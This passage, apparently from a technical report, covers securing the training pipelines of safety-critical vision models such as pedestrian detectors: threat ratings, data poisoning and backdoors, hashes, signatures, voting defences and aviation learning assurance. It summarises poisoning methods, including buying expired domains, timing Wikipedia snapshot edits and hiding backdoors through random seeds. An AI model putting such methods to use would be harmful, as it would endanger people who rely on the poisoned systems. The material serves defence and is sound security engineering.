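Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by what the attacker controls, so each attack can be matched to the list of assets. Someone who can only add images to the collection is limited to clean-label poisoning, whereas someone with access to the contractor's account can also change labels. A company that protects its labels but accepts images from any source therefore prevents the easier attacks, which alter labels, but not clean-label poisoning.

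Theft during development also matters for safety, even if the thief changes nothing, because attackers who know a model's structure, parameters and training data can mount stronger evasion attacks later. The threat analysis should therefore cover the confidentiality of the model file.

The classification covers only attacks that exploit how models learn from data. It leaves attacks on the computers around the model to traditional cybersecurity, so it omits the stolen password that began the example above. A team therefore needs to list both kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that most defences against the attacks in the classification rest on experiments, not proofs. A feasibility rating that relies on such a defence may become wrong as soon as someone publishes a way around it.

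The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 also addresses security threats to AI systems. Work on it began in 2022, and ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a Serbian standards institute catalogue entry, gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. The standard applies to organisations of any kind and explains threats, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary from a security consultancy, it covers at least a dozen threats in about a page each, and an annex maps attacks to assets and life-cycle stages.

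That annex should be a useful checklist for a detector team, but it gives each threat only a page and can't replace an analysis of the team's own pipeline. IsecT also criticises the standard for largely disregarding insiders. This is a serious gap for training data, because annotators and engineers already have the access they need to change labels.

### How subjective the ratings are

Another analyst could easily rate the contractor's account differently. If she thinks a proficient attacker could use published methods and that annotators share passwords, she would lower expertise to 3 and the window of opportunity to 1. The sum would then be 11, making feasibility high and the risk 5. A colleague might count the months until the next release as time the attack needs, which would raise the time factor to 17 and the sum to 30, for a risk of 2. His reading seems wrong, since waiting requires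 no effort from the attacker, but the scale doesn't clearly rule it out.

Breier and Hou cite industry researchers who also reported that the points method gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. In Breier and Hou's own calculations, the same attack on a car's computer could receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether someone had already published the attack method and who had access to the part.

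The standard's two other example methods are more consistent, but they don't distinguish easy physical attacks from hard ones. One considers only the attacker's route, so it rates every attack over a network as highly feasible and gives every attack that needs physical access a very low feasibility rating. The other uses a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities and also gives every physical attack the lowest rating. If recording cars store their images on removable disks, both methods would rate the feasibility of tampering with a disk as very low, whether the disk is in a safe or on an open shelf.

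Researchers have tried to find better measures for learned components. *FRAME* (2025) considers factors such as whether the attacker can reach the training data and the labels, whether the developers validate their data, and how often they retrain. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) studied machine learning in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value can represent the attacker's effort. They use four values, which represent the effort more faithfully than one number, but the analyst has to interpret each value separately and make the final judgement.

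The best reply to the criticism is to require evidence for any rating of an attack as difficult. Breier and Hou propose such a rule for attacks on hardware. A low feasibility rating is a claim that the system resists the attack, so the analyst may not count that resistance until it has been shown. Depending on what is at stake, the evidence may be a recorded argument, a summary of an evaluation, or test results that the team can review. Analysts also have to assume that the attacker is copying a known method rather than inventing one.

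The rule works as well for training data. Until a test shows that no one person can change reviewed labels alone, the team rates the contractor's account as if anyone with a password could do so. Analysts may still disagree about an attacker's expertise, but they can no longer lower the risk rating by assuming good protection. Because every car runs the same detector, a successful attack affects far more than one vehicle, which justifies asking for test results as well as an argument.

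Tests can also confirm that an attack path is real. Yang, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, used language models to generate threat analyses in four automotive projects. Penetration testers confirmed 11 critical attack paths that the system had found, and the manufacturers and suppliers fixed them. These tests are good evidence that the paths existed, but they do not validate the ratings of paths that looked too difficult to test.

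Customers and suppliers may soon be able to agree on a "targeted attack feasibility", which Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes as the rating that an attack should have once the protections are in place. A carmaker could then tell its annotation contractor that the feasibility of changing a reviewed label must be no higher than low. Wooderson expected PAS 8475 to be published in early 2026, but the German standards institute DIN still listed it as a draft in July in its catalogue entry, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026).

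### From threats to hazards

Safety engineers need to know which attacks could injure someone. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check in which security experts collect the damage scenarios that seem relevant to safety, then work with safety experts to compare them with the hazard analysis. Many of the scenarios will match hazards already in the analysis. For example, a poisoned detector that overlooks people leads to a missed pedestrian, a hazard that SMIRK's developers identified without considering attackers. Poisoning adds a cause of this hazard but doesn't change its severity.

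Other damage scenarios have no counterpart in the hazard analysis. Some concern only security, such as the theft of images of passers-by. Others can reveal a gap in the hazard analysis. Engineers normally consider one car at a time, so they might not think of an attacker who makes thousands of cars brake unnecessarily in the same minute and blocks the roads for ambulances.

Even where the safety and threat analyses match, the ratings from one can't be used in the other. ISO 26262 bases the integrity level on severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and how well the driver can control it. A potentially fatal failure that the driver can't control gets level D if the situation is common, but only level A if it is very rare. Lowering the level for rare situations makes sense for random faults, but an attacker can wait for the rare situation or create it.

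Poisoned training data can also defeat redundancy. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But if both learned from the same poisoned images, the trigger in those images can make them fail together. SMIRK's second model, which checks whether an image resembles the training data, might not flag images with the trigger, because the training data would include such images.

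A company can estimate how often cameras break from thousands of cameras, but it has no comparable record of attacks on training data, and a newly published method can suddenly make a rare attack common. Analysts therefore rate how feasible an attack is instead of estimating its frequency. Since a "low" rating is not a number of attacks per hour, they cannot add it to a failure rate and compare the total with a limit such as one in a billion. The safety case can instead state that the measured miss rate applies as long as nobody has tampered with the data or the model, and the security evidence then has to support that condition.

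### Conflicts between safety and security

*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) notes that safety and security can conflict, reinforce each other or do neither. File hashes are an example of reinforcement, because they reveal both a damaged disk and a manipulated image.

Failing safe can conflict with staying available. Suppose a car checks its model file at start-up and finds that it has changed. Refusing to run the file protects against a planted backdoor, and in a car with a driver, switching off automatic pedestrian braking with a clear warning may be acceptable. But refusing also gives attackers an easier goal than a working backdoor, because corrupting any part of the file turns off pedestrian braking in every car they reach. A driverless car can't switch off its detector at 70 km/h. It needs a fallback, such as the previous approved model or a controlled stop, and the fallback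 needs its own protection.

An assessor wants to see the training data, the model and the results for each condition, but a list of the conditions in which the detector fails would also help an attacker. The company can let assessors inspect this material on its premises instead of sending copies. But it shouldn't count secrecy as strong protection, because anyone can buy a car and study its detector. Breier and Hou treat knowledge of a system as public unless evidence shows that attackers need information they can't recover from a unit they own.

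The disciplines also disagree about updates, because an urgent security fix changes a system that assessors have already approved.

### Methods for joint analysis

Several methods aim to find such conflicts, and shared causes of harm, by analysing safety and security together. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes some that extend familiar safety techniques, including STPA-Sec, which adds attackers to the search for unsafe interactions, and SAHARA, a structured brainstorming method similar to a HAZOP with extra guidewords for security. Engineers can also add attacks to a fault tree, so that it includes both a tired annotator and a stolen account as possible causes of a wrong label.

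The evidence that these methods work is thin. The same framework cites a case study from the car industry which found that STPA-Sec was most useful in the concept phase and insufficient on its own. It also warns that fault trees can lead analysts to misidentify attack paths. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents software that combines safety and security models, but its user study was a two-hour workshop that gathered opinions from experts who knew more about safety than about security. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the risk levels in their combined analysis on their own judgement.

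Such studies can show that a method is usable, but not that it finds more dangers than two separate teams who compare their results. A better experiment would be to plant known weaknesses in one system, give it to joint and separate teams, and count how many each finds. Meanwhile, a company with limited time should probably start with the cross-check of damage scenarios against hazards, because it needs no new tools and the two groups only have to compare their lists.

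## Security controls in the training pipeline

After a threat analysis has shown where an attacker could enter the training pipeline, the team has to close those routes. In the example of the annotation contractor's stolen password, the team required a second person to approve any change to an accepted label. Other routes need other controls, and each control protects only part of the pipeline from the camera to the car.

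### Access control and separation of duties

The simplest control is to limit who can change what. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, requires developers to create separate environments for development and tuning, and to give each user only the access they need. Non-public training data may exist only in the training and development environments. For example, annotators could then edit labels but not open the training server, and the engineers who write the training code couldn't edit labels.

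Separation of duties means that some actions need two people. For a pedestrian detector, *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring both a data scientist and a security engineer to approve each new model version. Stealing one person's password is then not enough to release a model.

These controls fail if the two people collude, or if the second one approves hundreds of changes a day without checking them. An administrator who can rewrite the access rules can bypass them. Small teams often have to give one person several roles, which Zhang and colleagues point out can weaken the separation between roles. Access control also does not stop harmful images from someone authorized to add them, such as a partner company with its own recording cars.

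### Hashes and the web-scale datasets of 2023

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. If a team hashes every file when reviewers accept it and again before training, it will notice any change made in between. It won't notice changes made before the first hash, or changes by someone who can also replace the list of hashes.

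*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed both the value and the limits of hashes. Many large image datasets of the time were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

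Adding a hash of each image to the list prevents this attack, because the download software can discard any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted hashes afterwards. But the check also discards images that someone has merely resized or saved in another format. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The perceptual hashes that help teams find near-copies would tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match one.

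Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets had always included hashes, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one script per dataset verified them.

Carlini and colleagues' second attack works even when everyone checks the data against a hash, because the text is poisoned before the hash is computed. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a fixed schedule, and an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when the software will copy a given article. A malicious edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles this way, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. To counter the attack, Wikipedia could copy articles in random order or hold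 back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

A carmaker that records its own images avoids the resizing problem because it keeps the original files. It should compute the first hash as early as possible, ideally in the recording car. It can also apply the remedy for Wikipedia by waiting after the last label change before freezing the dataset, so that reviewers can examine late changes.

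### Signed provenance records and bills of materials

A hash shows that a file has changed, but not who changed it. To trace changes to a person, a team needs provenance records that each person digitally signs with their own secret key. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later revises it sign the revision. The records go into a database that allows additions but no edits, and a permanently cropped or resized image becomes a new entry. Before each training run, the team verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team aborts the run and audits the whole database.

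A database that allows no edits seems to conflict with people's right to have their images deleted. One solution is to store the images elsewhere and put only their hashes in the database. The company can then delete a pedestrian's image without changing the recorded history of the dataset.

A signature shows which key was used, but not always who used it. If annotators share a key, or an attacker steals one, the record points to the wrong person. Dishonest employees can also put valid signatures on their own harmful changes. But once investigators find one such change, they can look up everything else that person signed.

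A bill of materials for a model lists what went into it, including the datasets and their versions, any pretrained network, and the software libraries. ETSI mentions software bills of materials only in its references, but it requires much of their content, including an inventory of assets and how they depend on each other. For public training data, it recommends recording at least the source and the time of download, so that developers can tell whether a reported poisoning attack affected them.

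A bill of materials makes the response to an attack much faster, though it doesn't prevent one. Suppose a company learns that a public image collection contained poisoned files between March and May. With the bill, it can find out the same day which of its models used that collection and which download each one used. The bill can't include what the company doesn't know, such as the training images for a pretrained network whose supplier won't disclose them.

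### Isolated and repeatable training

The training server should have no open internet connection and should run only software versions that engineers have approved, to keep out altered software libraries. These controls don't help if the engineers approved an altered version.

Even a signed record of a training run does not prove that the server did what the record says. A second team can check the record if the training is repeatable, meaning that the same data, code and settings always produce exactly the same model. That team repeats the training on its own server and compares the hashes of the two models. If the hashes match, an attacker could have altered the model only by tampering with both runs in the same way.

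In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) make training more repeatable by sorting the images before each run and fixing the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. For a safety-critical system, the reviewers should choose the seed, and only after the team has frozen the data and code. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could tamper with the random numbers to hide a backdoor, as in the second construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues.

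It is hard to train a large network twice and get exactly the same model. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify these tiny differences. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this slows training and usually requires identical hardware. If the two models still differ slightly, the teams can compare their accuracy, but this is a much weaker check because a well-designed backdoor hardly affects accuracy.

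*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) acknowledges that developers can track source code well, but not every aspect of the data processing and training behind a model's final parameters. It asks them to document the parts that their secure practices don't cover.

Repeating the training also reproduces the effects of any poisoned data. Two honest servers that train on the same poisoned images will produce models with the same backdoor and matching hashes.

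### From the image folder to the car

The finished model needs protection too, because someone could replace it on its way to the car. ETSI requires developers to release hashes of any model components they share. But an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash next to it. A signature is safer because the attacker would also need the secret key to forge it.

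Hashes and signatures can link every step from the image folder to the car. If H is the hash function, the team computes

h_i = H(image i, label i) for each image,

D = H(h_1, h_2, …, h_n) for the whole dataset,

W = H(model file) for the trained model,

T = H(D, code, settings, seed, W) for the training run.

The label has to be part of the first hash, or the contractor's thief could change labels without changing any hashes. The chain could then look like this:

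| Step | What the record contains | Who signs | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Hash of each image, with time and place | The recording car | Annotators receive only images that match |
| Review | D, version of the labelling instructions | The data reviewer | The training server recomputes D and stops if it differs |
| Training | T and everything that went into it | The training server | A second team repeats the run and compares W |
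| Testing | W, hash of the verification data, results | The independent tester | The release officers compare W with the training record |
| Release | W, T, hash of the test report, version number | Two release officers | The car checks both signatures and recomputes W |

If someone changes one label among 100,000 after the review, that image's hash changes, and so does the dataset hash D. The training server detects the mismatch and stops. If someone replaces the model after its release, the car computes a different model hash W and rejects the file.

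The chain of signatures proves where the model came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is harmless. If the thief changes a label before the review and the reviewer overlooks it, the reviewer signs the poisoned dataset. Every later signature is valid, and the car accepts a detector with a backdoor. The same happens if an attacker poses for the recording car with a chosen pattern on their jacket, or if the company that trains the model is dishonest. The chain still helps once someone discovers the poisoning, because it shows which models were trained on the poisoned data.

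The most important check before release is that the team tested the same file it is about to ship. Engineers often compress a network after testing so that it runs faster on the car's chip, which changes the file and can change the network's behaviour. They should test the compressed version and put its hash in the release record. ETSI requires security testing of every model before release and recommends independent testers. These tests can expose many weaknesses, but they are unlikely to include the trigger that activates an attacker's backdoor.

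### Screening for poisoned data

Hashes and signatures can't detect poisoned examples that were in the data from the start, so teams also search for them. The NSA recommends using software to flag statistically unusual examples and cleaning the data again before every training run. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping a set of verified clean images, at least a tenth the size of the training data, and comparing new data with it.

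A screen for poisoned training data can miss poisoned images and flag clean ones. Suppose that 250 of 100,000 images are poisoned, and that a screen flags 90% of the poisoned images and 2% of the clean ones. Reviewers then have to check 2,220 flagged images, of which 225 are poisoned and 1,995 are clean. If the poisoned images look harmless, reviewers may return them to the dataset. The screen also misses 25 poisoned images, and an attacker who expects to lose 90% of them can insert ten times as many. If the team instead deletes every flagged image, it may lose rare but valid ones, such as those of people on crutches.

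A screen's success rate also depends on whether the attacker knows about it. In 2018, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues designed poisoned examples to get past several common screens. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. A supplier's claim that its screen finds 90% of poisoned images therefore means little unless the testers tried to evade the screen.

The agencies make fairly modest claims for such methods. The NSA calls filtering data for large general-purpose models "a best-effort endeavor", and ETSI expects developers to discover poisoning after training, "if at all".

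The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few of them. This advice looks doubtful for backdoors, because extra clean text did not make the poisoning less effective in later experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Voting among separately trained models

A team can limit how much influence any one training example has instead of looking for the poison. Levine and Feizi split the training data into k parts, train a separate model on each, and have the models vote on every input. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or removing an example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

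Suppose 51 models vote on whether an image shows a pedestrian, and 40 say yes and 11 say no. An attacker who adds 14 poisoned examples can flip at most 14 votes, which leaves 26 to 25, so the answer stays the same. A fifteenth could reverse it. In general, if n_1 models vote for the winning answer and n_2 for the runner-up, the vote can withstand

r = ⌊(n_1 − n_2) ÷ 2⌋

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If ties go to the runner-up, n_2 counts as one higher.) Here r = ⌊29 ÷ 2⌋ = 14. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, so the same vote withstands only 7 altered examples.

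Unlike a screen, this guarantee holds against every possible poisoned example. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on unpoisoned data.

The main cost is accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on German traffic signs:

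| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed examples that the vote withstands on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

A single network of this type, trained on all of CIFAR-10, gets over 90% right. Using more models can in principle protect against more poisoned examples, but here the individual models became so inaccurate that the votes were too close for that. The guarantees are also small, since nine examples are 0.018% of the 50,000 training images. For the other half of the test images, the guarantee covers fewer examples or the prediction is wrong even without poisoning.

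A variant that defends only against changed labels works much better. Every model learns general visual features from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are split among the models. With 400 models, the vote was still 96% accurate on traffic signs, and for half the test images it withstood 176 changed training labels. This variant suits the annotation contractor's case well because, if the company records the images itself and hashes them in the car, a thief with the contractor's password can change only the labels.

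*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the guarantee somewhat by using each example to train several models. Better voting schemes may not add much more. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), splitting the data and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and the models learn as much as possible from each example. Further progress would then come from models that need fewer examples.

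Pedestrian detectors present further obstacles. The theorem covers models that choose from a list of answers, whereas a detector also has to locate people. Running 51 networks on every image takes about 51 times as much computation as running one of the same size. If all 51 start from the same pretrained network, a backdoor in that network can affect every vote. The method seems most realistic for a small second model that checks whether a part of the image shows a person.

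### Which controls the guidance asks for

The NSA guidance consists of recommendations, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. ETSI's standard is also voluntary, but a company that claims to comply must meet every provision worded with "shall", while those worded with "should" are recommendations.

| Control | NSA and partners | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Recommended, according to how sensitive the data are | Required, with separate environments |
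| Hashes | For data in storage and transfer | Required for model components given to others |
| Signatures | For the original data and every revision | Not named |
| Provenance | Signed database that allows only additions | Audit trail required, including the origin of public data |
| Bill of materials | Not named | Inventory of assets required |
| Isolated training | Secure computing environments | Separate environments required |
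| Repeatable training | Not named | Not named |
| Screening | Before every training run | Checks and cleaning of data required |
| Voting among models | Recommended in general terms | Not named |
| Tests before release | Whenever new data enter the model | Required |

A company could therefore comply with ETSI's standard without signing its datasets or models. A customer who wants the full chain has to ask for it in the contract.

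SP 800-218A is harder to compare. It adds AI-specific advice to NIST's general framework for secure software, such as including models, their parameters and the training pipeline in protected code storage. Booth and colleagues state that it isn't a checklist and that each organisation should choose practices according to its risks. It covers generative AI and large general-purpose models, so the developers of a pedestrian detector are not its intended readers, though they could borrow from it.

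### What the defences cost a pedestrian detector

Zhang and colleagues applied their framework to an existing pedestrian detector, using 2,975 training images and 500 test images from German cities. They combined four training defences: mixing patches of different images, stopping the training early, training on deliberately manipulated images, and passing what one network has learned to another. The poisoning attack gave each pedestrian label a 10% chance of being moved to something else, such as a tree or a streetlight.

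The table shows the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several rates of false alarms:

| Pedestrians | No attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Poisoned, undefended | Poisoned, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly large and mostly visible | 9.9% | 11.4% | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Small | 11.3% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 18.4% |
| Heavily hidden | 39.8% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 44.7% |

The defences prevented most of the damage for large, visible pedestrians, but only about half or less of it for the others. They increased the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds, which matters much less than the additional misses.

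Whether the defences are worthwhile depends on how likely the attack is. If q is the probability that someone has poisoned the data in this way, the defended detector misses fewer large, visible pedestrians on average when

11.4 × (1 − q) + 12.8 × q < 9.9 × (1 − q) + 21.7 × q,

which means when q is above about 14%. Few companies would think an attack on their data that likely. The threshold is lower if the company also worries about manipulated images on the road, against which the same defences helped even more. Still, the calculation suggests protecting the data first, because hashes and access controls reduce q without making the detector miss anyone.

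Stronger defences can raise the miss rate far more. In a separate comparison, an undefended detector had a final miss rate of 11%. Training on manipulated images raised it to 16%, and doubling the strength of the manipulation raised it to 24%, which is about as much harm as the poisoning did.

Zhang and colleagues tested only the training defences. They also call for signed training records, hashes, access controls and two-person approval, but did not measure how well any of these work. They did not test a backdoor either. Their attack, which moved a tenth of the labels to trees and streetlights, was crude, and annotators would probably have found it by checking a sample. The results are therefore little guide to how the detector would perform against a few hundred carefully chosen images.

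## Stage gates and the assurance case

A detector can be unsafe even if the data group counts its foggy images carefully and the security group signs every hash, because there can be a gap between the two groups' work. For example, reviewers might check the labels in March, and the team might train in May on files that nobody compared with the reviewed ones. Stage gates are decision points that close such gaps by letting development continue only when the responsible people have accepted specified evidence. An assurance case then argues from all the evidence to a claim about safety. Aviation is a good example because its European regulator has published objectives for every step.

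### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers can't trace requirements to code inside a trained network, so EASA proposes learning assurance in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The developer plans and documents work to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough, including on new inputs. The concept paper isn't binding, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

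The process looks like a W, two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers train a model and test it. In the second, they turn the model into software or hardware for the aircraft and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. An ordinary V for the rest of the system runs in parallel.

Pai's detector, which warns pilots who taxi towards a no-entry sign, could go through the W like this:

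| Step | What the team does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Lists the airports, light and weather in which the detector must work, and writes safety, security and data requirements | Expert review of the requirements |
| 2. Data management | Collects, labels and cleans images, then divides them into three datasets | Checks against the data requirements after each operation |
| 3. Learning management | Chooses the type of network, the training software and the pass marks | A written plan |
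| 4. Training | Trains candidate models and compares them | Training curves and comparison results |
| 5. Learning verification | Tests the chosen model on verification data, bad weather and manipulated images | Results, which also go to the safety engineers |
| 6. Implementation | Converts the model for the aircraft's computer | List of conversions and their effects |
| 7. Verification on the aircraft's computer | Repeats the tests there and connects the real camera | Comparison with the trained model |
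| 8. Check of the earlier checks | Confirms that the datasets and tests covered the operating conditions | Coverage analysis |
| 9. Requirements verification | Tests the detector within the full system | A result for each requirement |

If the detector fails in step 5, the team may have to return to its data or its training settings. EASA warns that this can invalidate the verification data, so the team may need a new set.

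The data requirements in step 1 cover most of the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 lists, including traceability and integrity. Every operation on the data has to be reproducible. The datasets and the tools that transformed them must be under version control.

Some of these rules are weaker than they look. When data come from outside, the company may declare a later point in the pipeline to be their origin, as long as it explains how the source was managed before that. Images poisoned before that point would then have a valid record of origin. In step 8, EASA expects the performance tests to cover all pairs of operating parameters, but these tests can miss combinations of three, such as a child in fog on an unlit road. EASA also wants evidence that training is reproducible, by which it mainly means that the chosen type of network shouldn't vary too much between training runs. That isn't enough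 for a second team to check a model by comparing hashes, which requires the two models to be identical.

EASA's three objectives for information security are for the developer to identify the security risks to the system and its datasets that could affect safety, document how it will reduce them, and verify that the protections work. Poisoning is one of the attacks to consider. EASA gives STRIP as an example of verification. This technique blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually constant, which suggests a hidden trigger. Like other tests, STRIP can expose a trigger only if the test images contain it. EASA says that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases.

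Developers can't make up for missing security work with a backup system. EASA lets them compensate for only partly meeting the learning objectives, for example with a monitor that switches to traditional software when the network's output looks wrong, but it doesn't allow this for gaps in the safety or security assessments. That seems right, because a backup designed around an incomplete list of threats may fail in the same attack as the network.

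EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds systems that learn by trial and error, reason from explicit knowledge, or operate with little or no human involvement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, reports that the W-shaped process remains and that EASA treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can trace an output to a rule, so the developer instead shows that the output occurred in conditions the team had declared the system could handle. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, likewise call the definition of these domains central to learning assurance.

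### The machine learning constituent

A company doesn't want to apply all this to a whole aircraft, so the learned part needs a clear boundary. EASA uses a unit called a constituent, which contains at least one item with a trained model, plus the ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. For Pai's detector, this could be the code that resizes camera images, the network, and the rule that confirms a sign after 6 detections in 12 images. Everything outside the boundary can follow existing aviation standards.

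The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE, uses the same idea but leaves security to other standards. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) outlines the standard's process. The team starts from the operating domain of the whole system and derives a narrower one for the machine learning constituent. It uses this narrower domain to develop the dataset and then the model. It then writes a description of the trained model for each hardware or software item that will run it, and engineers implement these descriptions on the aircraft's computer. These descriptions separate the data scientists' work from that of the software engineers, who already have their own standards.

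As *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains, the severity of a function's failures sets its development assurance level, which is aviation's integrity level. Level A, the highest, is for failures that could destroy the aircraft. ED-324 and EASA's concept paper both scale their objectives by this level. Depending on the level, an objective may be mandatory with independent confirmation that the developer has met it, mandatory without that confirmation, or optional. Data requirements can change with the level too. EASA might accept some overlap between training and verification data in a low-criticality system, but not in a critical one.

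In 2024, EASA said it would at first accept no learned items at levels A or B, so more evidence would not have been enough for the most critical functions. Its reasons were that it had too little experience and no agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives. It also ruled out lowering the level of any item inside a constituent. According to the blog post, proposed Issue 03 is more flexible and would let a system drop one level if it demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never where failures would be most catastrophic. The evidence for that benefit would have to be very good, because overestimating it would weaken all the other checks.

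### The six stages of AMLAS

EASA's objectives tell a developer what to show at each step. AMLAS, the York method, also provides a way to assemble the results into an argument. It has six stages:

| Stage | Main records | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the component, the system and its environment, with the component's safety requirements | The argument is about the right component in the right setting |
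| 2. Requirements | Machine-learning safety requirements and the results of validating them | A model that meets them would be safe enough |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three datasets, a log of how the team made them, validation results | The data are fit for training and testing |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log, results on development test data | The training was suitable |
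| 5. Verification | Results on verification data, with a log | The model meets its requirements on new inputs |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results, a log of erroneous behaviour | The component remains safe inside the whole system |

In stage 2, a team can test its requirements before it has a model. Paterson and colleagues suggest simulating a system that meets the requirements and observing what happens. For example, the team could simulate a pedestrian detector that misses as many images as the requirements allow. If the simulated car still hits people, the team learns before labelling any images that the requirements are too lenient.

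Each stage has a template for part of the argument, drawn in a notation that links claims to evidence and shows the assumptions and context. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim assumes that the system's safety engineers identified the right requirements, so using AMLAS can't make up for a wrong hazard analysis. Below the top claim, the argument splits into development and deployment. The claim that the model meets its requirements refers to the datasets, and the team attaches a separate argument there for trusting the data.

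The four data properties in AMLAS are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Integrity is not among them, so a team could finish the template without showing that its data kept those properties, and has to add that claim itself.

### A fragment for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the team wants to claim the following, with illustrative evidence:

- Claim A: on unlit roads at night, the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians.
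  - Claim B: the detector found all 299 pedestrians in the verification data for this condition. The evidence is the testers' signed report.
  - Claim C: those 299 encounters are typical of the unlit roads where the car will drive, and no pedestrian is missing from the labels. The evidence is the log of drives and a second search of the images by fresh annotators.
  - Claim D: the verification data are exactly those that the reviewers accepted. The evidence is a hash that the reviewers signed before the test and the testers recomputed, and a trial in which a security engineer tried to alter the data alone and failed.
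  - Claim E: the car runs the model that the testers tested. The evidence is the model's hash in the release record.

Claim A needs all four of the others. B and C come from testing and data management, D and E from security.

Suppose the team can't prove D because nobody signed a hash before the test. The verification data might originally have contained 302 pedestrians, three of whom the detector missed. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate would then be about 2.5%, and claim A would fail. If someone deleted those three encounters, the report would show 299 pedestrians and no misses. Claims B, C and E could all still be true, but they would no longer support A.

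An engineer who looks at the misses, decides that the images are too blurry to be a fair test, and removes them has the same effect as an attacker. Running the test again on the same files won't help, because the three encounters are still missing. The team has to restore a version that it can show the reviewers accepted, or collect new verification data.

If the team could not show that the training data hadn't been tampered with, the test result would still put an upper limit on the rate of ordinary misses. But the team could not argue that nobody had planted a trigger, so claim A would hold only for pedestrians who aren't wearing one. The assurance case therefore needs another claim like D for the training data, with its own signed hash.

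### One gate, specified

The best place for a strict gate is between data management and the training run that will produce the released model. A team that has already trained, tested and tuned a model on a dataset will be reluctant to accept that the dataset was wrong.

The team must bring this evidence to the gate:

- data requirements, each traced to a hazard
- the number of examples for each combination of conditions, with a list of those that fall short
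- results of the label checks, and of the search for overlaps between datasets
- the signed hash of the dataset
- the threat analysis, with a test behind every claim that an attack is difficult.

The safety lead and the security lead make the gate decision, and both have to agree. Neither should report to the project manager, because the project manager has a deadline to meet. The data manager presents the evidence but has no vote. The two leads sign a decision that names the dataset by its hash and states what the team may use it for.

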